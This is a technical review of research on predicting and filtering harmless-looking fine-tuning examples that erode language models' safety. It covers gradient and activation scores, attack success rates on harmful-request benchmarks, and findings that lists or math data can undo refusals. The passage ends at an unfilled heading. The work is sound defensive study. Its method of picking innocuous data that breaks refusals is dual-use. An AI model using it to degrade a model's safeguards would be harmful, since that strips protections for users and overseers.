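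Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, with a single example in the batch, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry. The gradients (4, 3) and (0.4, 0.3) both become (1, 1), and a step with either would lower the harmful loss in the two-weight example by 0.07. The gradient (−4, 3) becomes (−1, 1) and lowers it by 0.01, although the plain rule predicted no change. LESS therefore compares the gradient on z′ with the step that Adam would take on z.

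Adam's step depends on earlier gradients, and gradients change quickly at the start of fine-tuning. LESS deals with both problems by first fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data for four epochs. With this warm-up, Llama-2-7B trained on the data LESS selected averaged 49.3% on three benchmarks. When Xia et al. took gradients from the existing chat model instead, the average was 46.2%, barely above the 46.0% for random data. This is discouraging for methods that must predict damage without a trial fine-tune, though the version without a warm-up also had to use the plain rule instead of the one for Adam. The method of He et al. takes gradients only from the starting model and selects 100 examples, so it depends less on how gradients change later.

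Gradient calculations are taking less time. Those for LESS took 48 hours on one processor. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight newer processors for *Follow the Gradient* (2026). They used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took gradients from its last four blocks of layers and stored them in compressed form. They also left out a correction for the curvature of the loss, because they only needed to rank the examples, not estimate how much each would change the loss.

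### Short answers score too high

LESS averages the loss over the words of an answer, so the gradient is an average too. Averaging many vectors that point in different directions gives a short one. If 100 words had gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, their average would be a tenth as long as each one. The plain dot product therefore favors short answers, and Xia and colleagues found that selecting data with it gave much worse models.

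The same bias toward short answers appears in safety research. He and colleagues normalized their gradients after the raw gradients selected short answers with no pattern they could interpret. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that without normalization, short answers tended to get higher risk scores even when they did not do more damage.

Normalizing removes this bias along with any useful information in the gradient's length. The dot product is accurate for the first step, since a short answer can move the weights further when training averages the loss in this way. But it predicts the effect of the whole run poorly, because the model may learn a short answer after a few steps and have little left to learn from it.

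### One step is not a training run

A one-step prediction can fail badly, as the random selections in the study by He and colleagues show. Their gradients had a negative cosine similarity with those of harmful examples, so the first step should have made harmful answers less likely. Yet after training on 100 random Alpaca examples for five epochs, about 25 steps, Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 13% of harmful requests on average, up from 0%. The gradients had changed during training, and the curvature of the loss can cause later steps to damage safety even when the first does not.

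Knowing how far the weights will move is not enough to predict how much safety the model will lose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. As this movement grew from 0 to 6.0, an automated safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

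Adding up one-step predictions also does not account for how examples combine. Xia and colleagues point out that two identical examples receive the same score, even though the second probably adds less than the first. They also note that a lower loss does not always mean better performance on the task. Similarly, a lower loss on harmful answers does not always mean a higher attack success rate.

### The vanishing safety gradient

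The first-order rule can fail to identify training examples that interfere with refusals when refusals are taken as z′, as the earlier two-example case shows. After training on task 1, the model's error on x₁ is zero, so the gradient of its loss there is zero and the predicted damage from any new example is also zero. Yet learning task 2 causes forgetting of up to 0.25a², all of it from the η² terms that the rule leaves out.

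Language models behave similarly. If a model gives each word of a refusal a probability of 0.999, there is almost nothing left to correct, and the gradient is tiny. When several refusals are acceptable, the gradients on individual answers need not vanish, but they cancel on average once the model produces each answer as often as the safety data does. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this an explicit assumption in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The first-order term then disappears, and for small movements Δθ the rise in safety loss is about

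½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes in each direction alter the model's outputs. They call the assumption idealized, and no real model satisfies it exactly.

There is some direct evidence that safety gradients shrink. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the Fisher matrix from gradients on 100 refusals, before and after training a model to refuse. Its largest values fell about a hundredfold in most layers. These values depend on squared gradients, so the gradients shrank roughly tenfold along the most sensitive directions. The refusals came from the same collection as the safety training data, and the effect should be strongest on such examples.

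A gradient test that uses only safe answers therefore becomes less reliable the better a model has learned those answers. Doan and colleagues noticed the same problem in a variant of gradient episodic memory, which gave the least protection to the tasks the network had learned most thoroughly. Normalizing the gradient does not solve this, because it only rescales whatever gradient remains, which may reflect the wording of a few poorly learned refusals.

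Harmful answers make better anchors in this respect because a safe model assigns them very low probability, so their loss is high and their gradients are usually large. But their loss can be too sensitive. If training doubles the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to two in a million, its loss falls by 0.69, even though the model still refuses almost every time. Safe answers can help as a second anchor, perhaps because a refusal in unfamiliar wording still has a sizable gradient. He and colleagues needed both kinds of anchor to rank examples correctly.

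## Can harmless-looking examples that erode safety be found by their gradients?

In 2024, He and colleagues tested whether a score computed before fine-tuning could identify the harmless-looking examples that most damage a model's safety. They scored the examples in Alpaca and Dolly in two ways, one based on the model's activations and the other on its gradients. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and compared the result with training on 100 random ones.

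### How the scores work

Both scores need an anchor set. The researchers took ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, from the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues had used. For the safe anchors, they paired the same ten requests with safe answers. Some of these answers were nearly identical refusals, and others explained in varied wording why the model would not help.

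Representation matching uses only the harmful anchors. It represents each example by the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word). For each harmful anchor, the researchers chose the harmless examples whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to the anchor's. This takes much less computation than calculating gradients.

Gradient matching relies on the first-order rule, by which a step on one example lowers the loss on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. He and colleagues computed each gradient from only the first ten tokens of the answer, since the opening words usually show whether a model is refusing. They scaled every gradient to length 1, then averaged the gradients of the harmful anchors into g_harm and those of the safe anchors into g_safe. A candidate example z with gradient g(z) gets the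 score

s(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe.

They call this bidirectional, or two-sided, anchoring. Apart from the scaling, the score is proportional to the predicted change in

log [p(harmful opening) / p(safe opening)]

after one training step on z. A high score means that the step should make the model more inclined to start a harmful answer than a safe one. Both methods are advance predictors.

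### What 100 examples did

The researchers used keywords to remove harmful examples and refusals from both datasets. They then trained all the model's weights on each selection of 100 examples for five epochs, using five random seeds. They sent each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of answers that scored 5, meaning they were detailed and fully compliant. The original model's ASR was 0%.

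| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 examples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Examples selected by either score did far more damage than random ones. The gradient result on Dolly varied the most, with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points across the five runs, but the gap from random data is still large.

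The harmless lists that representation matching chose from Alpaca seem to have done about as much damage as the 100 openly harmful examples. Training on the harmful examples gave 65.8%, slightly below the figure for the lists. The order reversed when the researchers counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which gave 94.6% for the lists and 95.3% for the harmful data.

Fine-tuning on only the 100 examples chosen by gradient also eroded safety more than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The same was true of the 100 examples chosen from Alpaca by representation matching. The rest of the data may dilute the effect of these examples, but the runs on whole datasets also used a larger batch size and fewer epochs, so the comparison can't show whether dilution caused the difference.

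### Why the score needs safe anchors

He and colleagues also tried the simpler score g(z) · g_harm, without the safe anchors. It failed.

| Dataset | Anchors | ASR, 100 highest-ranked | ASR, 100 lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

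With only harmful anchors, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did at least as much damage as the highest-ranked. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples clearly did more. Testing only the top of the Alpaca ranking would have missed this problem, because the 46.6% for those examples is well above the 13.0% for random data.

The researchers suggest that one-sided similarity misses some confounding factor, but they don't identify it. It could be something the harmful and safe anchors have in common. Both use the same ten requests, so part of each gradient may reflect the subject or form of the conversation instead of the decision to comply. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients g_harm = (0.9, 0.3) and g_safe = (0.9, −0.3). The first component is shared, and the second reflects the difference between complying and refusing.

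| Candidate's gradient | Product with g_harm | Product with g_safe | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.54 | 0.90 | −0.36 |
| (0, 1) | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

The one-sided score ranks the first candidate as more dangerous, even though training on it would do more to make refusals likely than harmful answers. Subtracting the safe product cancels the shared part and reverses the ranking.

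This problem may also occur in Tulu 3, a much larger collection of fine-tuning data. Reddy and colleagues scored its examples only by their similarity to unsafe answers and removed the highest-scoring 20%. This removed 39.4% of a subset called WildJailbreak, including a plain refusal of a harmful request. The filter still made models safer overall, so a one-sided score can be useful even when it discards some examples that presumably protect the model.

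Adding safe anchors did not fully solve the problem on Dolly. The lowest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random data. This difference could have been chance, since the standard deviation was 12.0 points over five runs. But *DataShield* found the same pattern when it tested the two-sided score on three newer models, with 1,000 examples in each group. In all nine combinations of model and test set, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples did more damage than random ones, while the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did less. For Llama-3-8B on one test set, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples gave 55.5% and random ones 37.0%. A low score is therefore not a reason to consider a Dolly example safe.

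### Sensitivity to the anchors and the training settings

The choice of anchors makes a considerable difference. When ten hate-speech examples replaced the ten about illegal activities, fine-tuning on the highest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 40.2%, compared with 11.1% for the lowest-ranked. The highest-ranked examples still did more damage, but the gap was smaller than with the illegal-activities anchors. Ten examples from one category were enough to find data that made the model comply with many kinds of harmful request. He et al. suspect that a single category gives a less noisy average gradient than a mixture would.

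Five harmful anchors were too few. In a separate set of runs, cutting the number from ten to five reduced the ASR for the highest-ranked examples from 54.8% to 17.1%. Computing gradients from the first five answer tokens instead of the first ten had a smaller effect, reducing the ASR to 44.8%. These runs did not test more than ten tokens. *DataShield* argues that ten tokens miss signals further into an answer, but it compares whole methods that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ten-token limit.

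Smaller batches made the selected data more harmful. He et al. find this reasonable because a small batch is closer to the single-example step that the score describes. But when they halved the batch size from 20 to 10 in one-epoch runs, the ASR for the lowest-ranked examples rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, a larger increase than for the highest-ranked ones (48.8% to 55.8%). If the score had only become more accurate, the lowest-ranked examples should not have become more damaging. Halving the batch size also doubles the number of steps in an epoch, which may be a simpler explanation for both increases.

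### Lists and mathematics

The researchers found many lists, bullet points and mathematical questions among the selected examples. The top Alpaca examples by representation were all lists, such as five ways to motivate yourself. Gradient matching selected more varied examples. With the illegal-activities anchors, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list, and many others asked for a multi-step process. With the hate-speech anchors, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions, including a request for the sum of 2 and 6. About half of the top Dolly answers began as lists.

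A score could select lists for reasons unrelated to safety, so He and colleagues tested the formats directly. They used keywords such as "Calculate" or "Give a list of" to find list and mathematics examples in Alpaca, and drew 100 of each at random. The ASR was 39.4% after training on the lists, 56.3% after training on the mathematics, and 13.0% after training on random examples of all kinds. A user could flag both groups with a text search, without computing gradients.

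They repeated the experiment on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.4% |
| 100 random problems | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| 100 highest-ranked by gradient | 53.4% | 21.0% |
| 100 lowest-ranked by gradient | 19.4% | 19.2% |

The lowest-ranked problems did less than half as much damage as random ones. They also taught the model slightly less mathematics, though accuracy varied by one or two points between runs. Representation matching ranked the problems in the wrong order here, with 18.3% for its highest-ranked problems and 47.3% for its lowest-ranked. He and colleagues say this is because activations do not show how training on an example would change the weights.

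Fine-tuning on mathematics does not always erode safety. The damage varied widely between runs and depended on which questions were in the sample, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that GSM8K made Qwen3-4B safer. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed 20% of examples overall, but a smaller share of each of the three main mathematics subsets of Tulu 3, and only 7.9% of one of them. Within a subset, it removed more arithmetic word problems and less algebra. It also removed simple requests for a Python function 1.74 times as often as the average for their subset, and conversations with a Python error message 1.71 times as often. This may be because direct answers to direct requests reinforce a habit of complying. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, and they did not train models on each type of example separately.

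### Format, length or gradient direction?

Format has the best experimental support. He et al. took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, leaving the questions and nearly all the content unchanged. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Some edits were as small as adding "1." to the start of an essay about voting.

Such a small edit might matter because safety training depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. The researchers conjecture that training on lists shifts the model's opening from "I'm sorry, but" to one like "1. The first step is," after which it continues with the harmful content. The rewritten answers may also have done more damage because a model would rarely begin an essay with "1.", and Fraser and colleagues found that answers unlike the model's own erode safety more. A fair test would compare lists with other equally unusual openings.

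The test requests may exaggerate the effect of lists. AdvBench includes requests for step-by-step instructions and tutorials, which people naturally answer with numbered steps, and the fine-tuned models answered them that way. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) treats lists as one of several styles, along with poems and news articles, and finds that training a model to match a superficial style increases its safety risk. If the damage is greatest for requests in the same style as the training data, a test with few requests for instructions would show less harm from lists.

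The length of examples explains their effect on safety less well than their format does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by the length of their answers and trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from each of five points in the ranking. The ASR did not consistently rise or fall with length, and it was lowest, at 1.82%, for the shortest answers, which averaged about three tokens. In *DataShield*, the highest-scoring Dolly examples had longer answers and were more often brainstorming or open questions, while the low-scoring examples were mostly classification and questions about a given passage. But open-ended examples in Dolly also tend to have longer answers, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of length and openness. Reddy and colleagues found that the examples they removed were clearly shorter than the rest in only 6 of 11 major subsets.

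Gradient direction helps identify damaging examples in a way that format alone cannot explain. Every example in GSM8K is a worked mathematics problem, yet the two-sided gradient score separated the more damaging problems from the less damaging ones. In Alpaca, randomly chosen lists and mathematics examples did less damage than the examples with the highest gradient scores, although for mathematics the difference is within the variation between runs.

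However, gradient direction alone is a poor guide to how much damage the data does. The cosine with the harmful gradients was about five times as high for lists as for GSM8K, but 100 random examples of each gave almost the same ASR, 39.4% and 41.0%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that later work found that harmless examples with unusually large gradients also erode safety. Guo and colleagues found that avoiding gradients that conflict with safety reduces the damage but does not eliminate it.

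Format and gradient direction also partly overlap as explanations. He et al. compute the gradient from the first ten tokens of an answer, where list formatting is most apparent, so the score may detect dangerous formats partly because it measures how an answer begins.

### Do the same examples damage other models?

He and colleagues fine-tuned three more models on the Alpaca examples they had selected with Llama-2-7b-Chat.

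| Model | Random | Chosen by gradient | Chosen by representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 13.0% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 28.8% | 61.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 43.3% | 57.0% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in every model. The advantage of gradient selection over random data shrank from 53.5 points in the original model to 33.0 in its 13-billion-parameter version, 17.4 in Llama-3 and 14.6 in Google's Gemma. The effect therefore seems to transfer partly to other models and to depend partly on the model that produced the scores. The decline for Gemma is harder to interpret because the researchers trained it at a lower learning rate. On Dolly, the examples chosen by representation were about twice as damaging to the 13-billion-parameter model (63.1%) as to the model used to choose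 them (31.8%).

Computing fresh scores for each new model does not guarantee a good ranking either. *DataShield* found that the examples with the highest two-sided scores did more damage than random ones in 17 of 18 comparisons on Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, ordered from highest-ranked to lowest-ranked, and checked whether the damage fell from each group to the next. It did in only one of six combinations of model and dataset, Llama-3.1-8B with Dolly. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, training on the highest-ranked group produced the safest model, with an ASR of 3.45%, compared with 38.73% for the middle group.

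Part of this failure may come from how Wang, Zhang and colleagues computed the score. They subtracted the products with two separate safe anchors at full weight:

s(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe1 − g(z) · g_safe2.

A component that all three anchors share has a net weight of −1 in this formula, so an example can get a low score just for resembling the anchors in subject or form.

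## Do newer scores rank examples better, and does removing the flagged ones help?

He et al. built their score from gradients on a handful of harmful and safe answers, and in later tests it often ranked groups of examples in the wrong order. Newer scores compare a different quantity, use different reference data or take gradients from a different model. Several rank examples much better, but the one with the best results across the whole range requires three extra fine-tuning runs first. Fewer studies have tested whether removing the flagged examples makes a fine-tuned model safer.

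### Drift toward a harmful model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their score SQSD, short for Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation. It uses directions in weight space that they found by fine-tuning. They trained each model on 3,000 harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the result:

V_danger = θ_harmful − θ₀.

They did this with two collections of harmful answers, Aegis and BeaverTails, which gave two danger directions. They got a safety direction, V_safety, by training on about 10,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Moving the weights along either danger direction made all three of their models less safe.

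In their fine-tune of Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the weights kept moving along both danger directions but hardly moved along the safety direction. Most of the safety loss came late, after the drift had slowed. The same steady drift appeared in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, though Llama-3.1-8B lost its safety more evenly on Alpaca. Increasing the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000 raised Qwen3-8B's final movement along the BeaverTails direction from about 8 to 12 and lowered its safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

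Some of this drift may be unrelated to harm. The danger directions come from ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, so they probably include changes that any such training would cause. The safety direction comes from a different training method. A third direction, from a harmless fine-tune, would have been a useful control.

SQSD estimates how much one training step on an example z would add to the drift. Let ΔW_m(z) be the change that the step makes to weight matrix m. After scaling every change and direction to length 1, the score is

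SQSD(z) = Σₘ [ΔW_m(z) · V_danger,m − ΔW_m(z) · V_safety,m].

The first-order rule gives this a simple meaning. Before scaling, the danger part is approximately

η[ℓ(z; θ₀) − ℓ(z; θ_harmful)].

SQSD gives an example a high score if the model trained on harmful answers assigns the example's answer a higher probability than the original model does. He et al. used the first training step toward harmful answers as their reference, while SQSD uses the result of a whole training run.

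Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran SQSD and a reward model through the same five-group test as the gradient score of He and colleagues. The reward model is an existing model that rates how safe a text is and requires no gradients. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after training on each group from Dolly, with SQSD using the BeaverTails direction.

| Model | Score | Highest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest |
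|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | SQSD | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Reward model | 44.4% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

With SQSD, the damage fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 settings, compared with one of six for the gradient score of He and colleagues. SQSD had a smaller advantage at the extremes, where the average gap between the highest and lowest groups was 49.9 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for the reward model, which simply rates the text. The reward model therefore found many of the most damaging examples, although it ordered the middle of the ranking poorly.

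How much damage each group does relative to the others can also depend on the test. When SQSD ranked Alpaca examples for Qwen3-8B, training on the middle-ranked group gave an ASR of 18.7% on the main set of harmful requests and 76.0% on AdvBench. On AdvBench, that group did more damage than the highest-ranked one.

SQSD scores transfer well between models. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B put the Dolly groups in the right order for two larger Qwen3 models and for Llama-3.1-8B. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the attack success rate was 28.9% after training on the highest-scoring group and 2.0% after training on the lowest.

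However, SQSD can't predict damage before any training, because it needs a trial run on harmless data as well as the two fine-tunes that supply the directions. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers took the gradients for the danger part at step 5,850 of a Dolly run of about 6,250 steps, when most of the damage had already happened. They chose this step because safety was changing fastest there relative to the drift. With a less sensitive starting point, the ASR for the highest group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. The researchers also used the same Dolly checkpoint to rank Alpaca, so the trial run can use different data from the data being ranked, and a company might need only one trial run for each model.

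The choice of checkpoint also makes the results look somewhat better than a user should expect. The researchers usually used the most sensitive checkpoint, but in three of the 12 settings they used the third or fourth most sensitive because the first did not rank the data well. They could only know this by fine-tuning on the groups and measuring the damage.

### Scores from activations

Computing activations takes a single pass through the starting model, without gradients or extra fine-tuning. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), Li, Li and colleagues (2025) improved on the earlier activation score by choosing a better layer and adding safe reference examples. LARF scales one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20% and counts how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model refuses. It selects the layer whose scaling changes this number most, which is the 13th in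 Llama-3-8B. Each example's score is the cosine similarity between its activations at that layer and the average for harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average for refusals.

In the LARF paper's own test, training Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples LARF ranked highest gave an ASR of 39.0%, compared with 18.5% for random examples and 12.5% for those chosen by the two-sided gradient score. LARF did less well in the five-group test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Its highest group gave 84.2% on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, more than SQSD's, but only 1.3% on Llama-2-7B, where its middle group gave 15.8%.

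*DataShield* bases its score on an explanation of what fine-tuning changes. It identifies two directions in Llama-3-8B's activations, one separating harmful requests from harmless ones and the other separating compliance from refusal. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the activations on harmful requests had moved considerably toward compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless requests were still easy to separate. The model could apparently still distinguish harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them, which fits the proposed tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

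To find the compliance direction, the method takes 100 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Let h(x, y) be the model's activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of answer y. Then

v = average h(x, harmful answer) − average h(x, refusal).

The method uses the layer where the two kinds of answer are furthest apart relative to the variation within each kind. With v scaled to length 1, the score of a training example with answer y′ is

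s = [h(x, y′) − h(x, y)] · v,

where y is the answer that the model would have given itself. A high score means that the training answer is more compliant than the model's own. Generating y for every example takes too long, so in practice the method replaces h(x, y) with the activations at the last token of the request. This makes it a practical advance predictor but gives up the direct comparison with the model's own answer.

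The researchers justify the shortcut by showing that average scores correlated above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of compliance across several datasets. That was an easy test, because some of the datasets paired ordinary requests with stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that."

On Llama-3.1-8B with Dolly, training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples gave an ASR of 84.8%, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring gave 3.3%. The lowest-scoring examples did little damage in any of the combinations tested, unlike the lowest-scoring examples under the two-sided gradient score. The gap from random data is less certain. *DataShield* reports 21.5% for random Dolly examples on this model, while Li and colleagues found 54.0% on the same set of requests. On another of the three test sets, the random results for Alpaca and Dolly are identical to two decimal places for all three models, which suggests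 a copying error.

Llama Guard, a moderation model that labels text as safe or unsafe, also found many damaging examples. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples it rated most likely to be unsafe gave an ASR of 82.5%, not far below the 91.0% for *DataShield*. But the 1,000 it rated safest gave 66.8%, which was higher than the ASR for random data. Like the reward model, Llama Guard was better at finding the worst examples than at ordering the rest.

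All these scores may succeed on Dolly partly because they find mildly harmful examples in it. One of the examples that *DataShield* ranks highest explains how to trick a parent into believing that a child is too sick for school. Such examples teach a model to help with requests it might otherwise question.

### Selecting by gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ignored direction and ranked examples by the length of their gradients,

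G(z) = ‖∇ℓ(z; θ₀)‖.

Scoring examples by gradient size needs no anchor set. The researchers reason that a large gradient means the example's answer is very different from what the model would say, so training on it may undo changes made by safety training. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, and 3,000 random ones.

| Model | ASR before | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
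|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The full method selects examples during training. From each batch, it drops examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of the batch with gradient sizes closest to the median. Bach and colleagues used it on four tasks in sequence: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate, averaged over the stages, was 10.2%, compared with 31.1% for random selection and 36.7% for ordinary training. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered it to 8.4%, but the model learned the tasks slightly less well. The method takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

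The researchers also tried gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient without removing any examples. It lowered the attack success rate only to 31.2%, so they conclude that the problem is the examples rather than the size of the steps. This evidence is weak, because they trained with a version of Adam, which already rescales every step.

Other tests do not support gradient size as a general rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried an earlier score that combines gradient size with answer length, and it did not order the five groups correctly in any of six settings. On Qwen3-8B with Alpaca, the group it ranked highest gave an ASR of 2.9%, and the group it ranked lowest gave 25.8%. They also explain that short answers have large gradients because the first token and an early end are both hard to predict, and a short answer has few ordinary tokens to average them with.

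### What each score requires

SEAL, an older method, learns its ranking by training. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give every example an adjustable weight and look for the weights that produce the safest model. If σᵢ is the weight on example zᵢ, the problem is to choose the weights that minimize

L_safe(θ*), where θ* minimizes Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ).

Solving this exactly would require fully fine-tuning the model for every choice of weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model at the same time, one on the user's data and the other on both that data and a set of safe answers. If the second copy fits an example worse than the first, the example probably conflicts with safety, so SEAL lowers its weight. Responses from models trained on SEAL's selection won 8.5% to 9.7% more comparisons than those from models trained on a random selection. A smaller model can learn the ranking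 for a larger one, but SEAL still requires training on the user's data, so it doesn't predict safety erosion in advance either.

*DataShield* compares the time needed to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama-3-8B.

| Score | Signal | Advance predictor? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | Activations | Yes | 0.17 hours |
| *DataShield* | Activations | Yes | 0.5 hours |
| Two-sided gradient score | Gradients | Yes | 3.5 hours |
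| SEAL | Losses during training | No | 40 hours on two processors |

### Removing a fifth of the data

Training on only the worst examples shows whether a score can find them, but a company would remove them and train on the rest. *DataShield* tests removal with 10,000 examples from each dataset, dropping the 20% that each method ranks as most dangerous. Two sets of figures are identical in the results for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, probably by mistake, so the results for Llama-3.1-8B are more useful. That model's ASR was 11.0% before fine-tuning.

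| Examples removed | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| 20% by the two-sided gradient score | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| 20% by SEAL | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| 20% by LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| 20% by *DataShield* | 32.5% | 47.0% |

Every filter helped, and the activation scores helped most. But even with the best filter, fine-tuning on Alpaca made the model about three times as likely to answer harmful requests, and fine-tuning on Dolly made it more than four times as likely. Either the scores miss many dangerous examples or much of the damage comes from examples that are not unusual. The test did not include a model trained with a random 20% of the data removed, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data.

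Li and colleagues also tested filtering on more specialized data and found smaller gains. On programming data, LARF lowered Llama-3-8B's ASR to 22.0%, compared with 28.0% for the random baseline. On medical questions the figures were 28.8% and 29.3%, and on mathematics 18.0% and 18.8%. Datasets with only one kind of task probably contain fewer safety-degrading examples to filter out.

### The largest test

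Reddy and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, makes gradients small enough to store for every example. For each layer, the gradient is a large matrix, which random projection shrinks to 32 rows and 32 columns. The method then approximates this matrix by the product of two vectors, u and v, so that 64 numbers replace 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

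Σ over layers (u · u′)(v · v′).

To save more time, it computes gradients only in the last four blocks of layers. The researchers chose this number by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which mathematics questions a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and using more added little. With these savings, processing the whole collection took about an hour.

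The researchers also used a far larger anchor set than earlier work did, with 43,469 unsafe answers grouped into clusters. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to these answers and called the remainder SafeTulu. They trained four models on each version of the data, with three random seeds, and measured the ASR under an automated jailbreak test.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
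|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the two-sided gradient score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. This is better evidence than the *DataShield* experiment, because removing random examples did not help the three small models. The judge, which rated every example for unsafe content, did little better than random removal.

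The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative and refers to Qwen's drop from 47.7% to 37.0%, about 11 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the relative reduction is 40%, but the absolute reduction is under 5 points, and removing examples at random accounts for 2 of them. On a second jailbreak test, SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate by 3 to 7 points.

Training on SafeTulu improved safety without an obvious loss of ability. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K was 58.1% after training on SafeTulu and 52.6% after training on the full dataset, though the full-data result varied a lot between seeds. The corresponding scores were 32.6% and 33.4% for Llama-3.2-1B, and 67.5% and 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. SafeTulu changed how often models refused harmless test requests by less than 4 percentage points in either direction, so the models had not become safer simply by refusing more.

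Removing more data does not always lower the attack success rate (ASR). For Llama-3.2-1B, ASR fell to 33.7% with 10% of the data removed and 30.3% with 20% removed, but rose to 39.0% with 40% removed, probably because the larger cut also removed examples that teach the model to refuse. The 20% result may slightly overstate the benefit, since it was the best of the fractions tried on this model.

The experiment also addresses a different question from most studies of safety erosion. Tulu 3 contains many refusals, so training on it can teach safety as well as erode it. Models trained without the flagged examples were safer than those trained with them, but there are no results for the models before training, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety they lost. Both tests used jailbreaks, so the effect on plain harmful requests is unknown.

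### Gradients before and after the damage

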